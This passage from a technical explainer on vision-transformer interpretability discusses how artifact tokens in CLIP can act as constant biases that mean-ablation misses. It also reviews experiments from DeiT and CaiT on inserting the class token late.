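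If the vector a head copies from an abnormal token and the attention weight on that token are both the same for every image, the head copies a constant. Mean-ablation in the final sum can't detect this constant, because it removes only what varies between images.

For example, suppose a late head gives the abnormal token a weight of 0.7 and an ordinary patch a weight of 0.3. The head copies (2, 4) from the abnormal token in every image. It copies (4, 0) from the patch if the image shows a dog and (0, 4) if the image shows a cat.

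| | Dog image | Cat image |
|---|---|---|
| From the abnormal token | (1.4, 2.8) | (1.4, 2.8) |
| From the ordinary patch | (1.2, 0) | (0, 1.2) |
| Head's term | (2.6, 2.8) | (1.4, 4.0) |
| Deviation from the mean (2.0, 3.4) | (0.6, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.6) |

The abnormal token supplies most of the head's output, but the deviation from the mean contains only what came from the patch. The model may still need the layers and tokens that supply the constant part.

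Abnormal tokens can also affect the class token by taking attention away from other patches. In the example, without the abnormal token the ordinary patch would receive all the attention, and its contribution would be more than three times as large. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* suggests that this matters in the last layers, where replacing abnormal tokens with nearby ordinary ones raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 75.96% to 76.26%. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the model ranked the right image first for 37.47% of captions, up from 35.33%. These gains fit late aggregation, since the class token benefits from better access to the patches in those layers. Removing the abnormal tokens soon after they form, along with the patches that would otherwise take their place, made retrieval considerably worse.

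The bias interpretation is probably right for the largest entries, but a cosine of 0.98 doesn't show that the whole token is constant. The vectors (100, 5, 0) and (100, 0, 5) have a cosine of 0.998, although they agree only in the first entry. The smaller entries could still carry information about the image.

Li and colleagues report a result that gives some support to this. They gave the language model LLaVA only the 10% of patch tokens that CLIP's class token attends to most, chosen from either earlier or later layers. With the tokens chosen from later layers, LLaVA described objects less correctly, scoring 1.9 out of 5 instead of 3.6, but described the scene as a whole better. Tokens that were the same for every image couldn't have helped it describe the scene. However, 10% is several dozen tokens per image, so most of the tokens in this test were probably not abnormal.

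### Training with a late class token

In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) trained versions of DeiT-Small in which the class token joins the patches at different layers. This tests whether the token needs the early layers at all. DeiT-Small is a 12-layer vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. A token inserted at layer 10 can read the patches only in layers 10 and 11.

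| Class token inserted at layer | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (standard design) | 79.9 |
| 2 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 |
| 8 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 80.5 |
| 11 | 80.3 |
| No class token, patches averaged | 80.3 |

Leaving the class token out of the first ten layers didn't lower accuracy, and may have raised it slightly. The gain of 0.6 points is 300 of the 50,000 validation images. The paper lists one result per setting, so the differences of 0.1 points among the earlier insertions are too small to interpret. Touvron and colleagues suggest that a class token present from the start disturbs the exchange of information between patches, because the same weights must handle both that exchange and the summary for the classifier.

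A design called CaiT completely separates processing the patches from gathering their information into the class token. Ordinary layers first process the patches alone. The patches then stay fixed while one or more "class-attention" layers update only the class token. A model with 12 ordinary layers reached 80.8% accuracy with one or two class-attention layers and 80.6% with three, so one is enough for this model.

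These experiments show that late aggregation is sufficient for good classification, but not that a class token present from the beginning gathers information late. When Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated a larger DeiT with the standard design from the last layer downward, its accuracy declined gradually, which suggests that useful information was spread over more layers than in CLIP. DeiT's training objective also differs from CLIP's, and there seems to be no comparable insertion experiment for a model trained on image-text pairs.

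Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, removed or merged a fixed number of patch tokens at one layer at a time in DeiT-Small and measured how much the model's output changed. The change was largest for early layers and almost zero for the last one. This does not necessarily contradict late reading, although one might expect late removals to matter most if the class token reads late. An early disturbance passes through many more layers, which can amplify it before it reaches the class token. Their default method also merges tokens after each block's attention layer, so in the last block the class token has already finished reading the patches when the merging happens.
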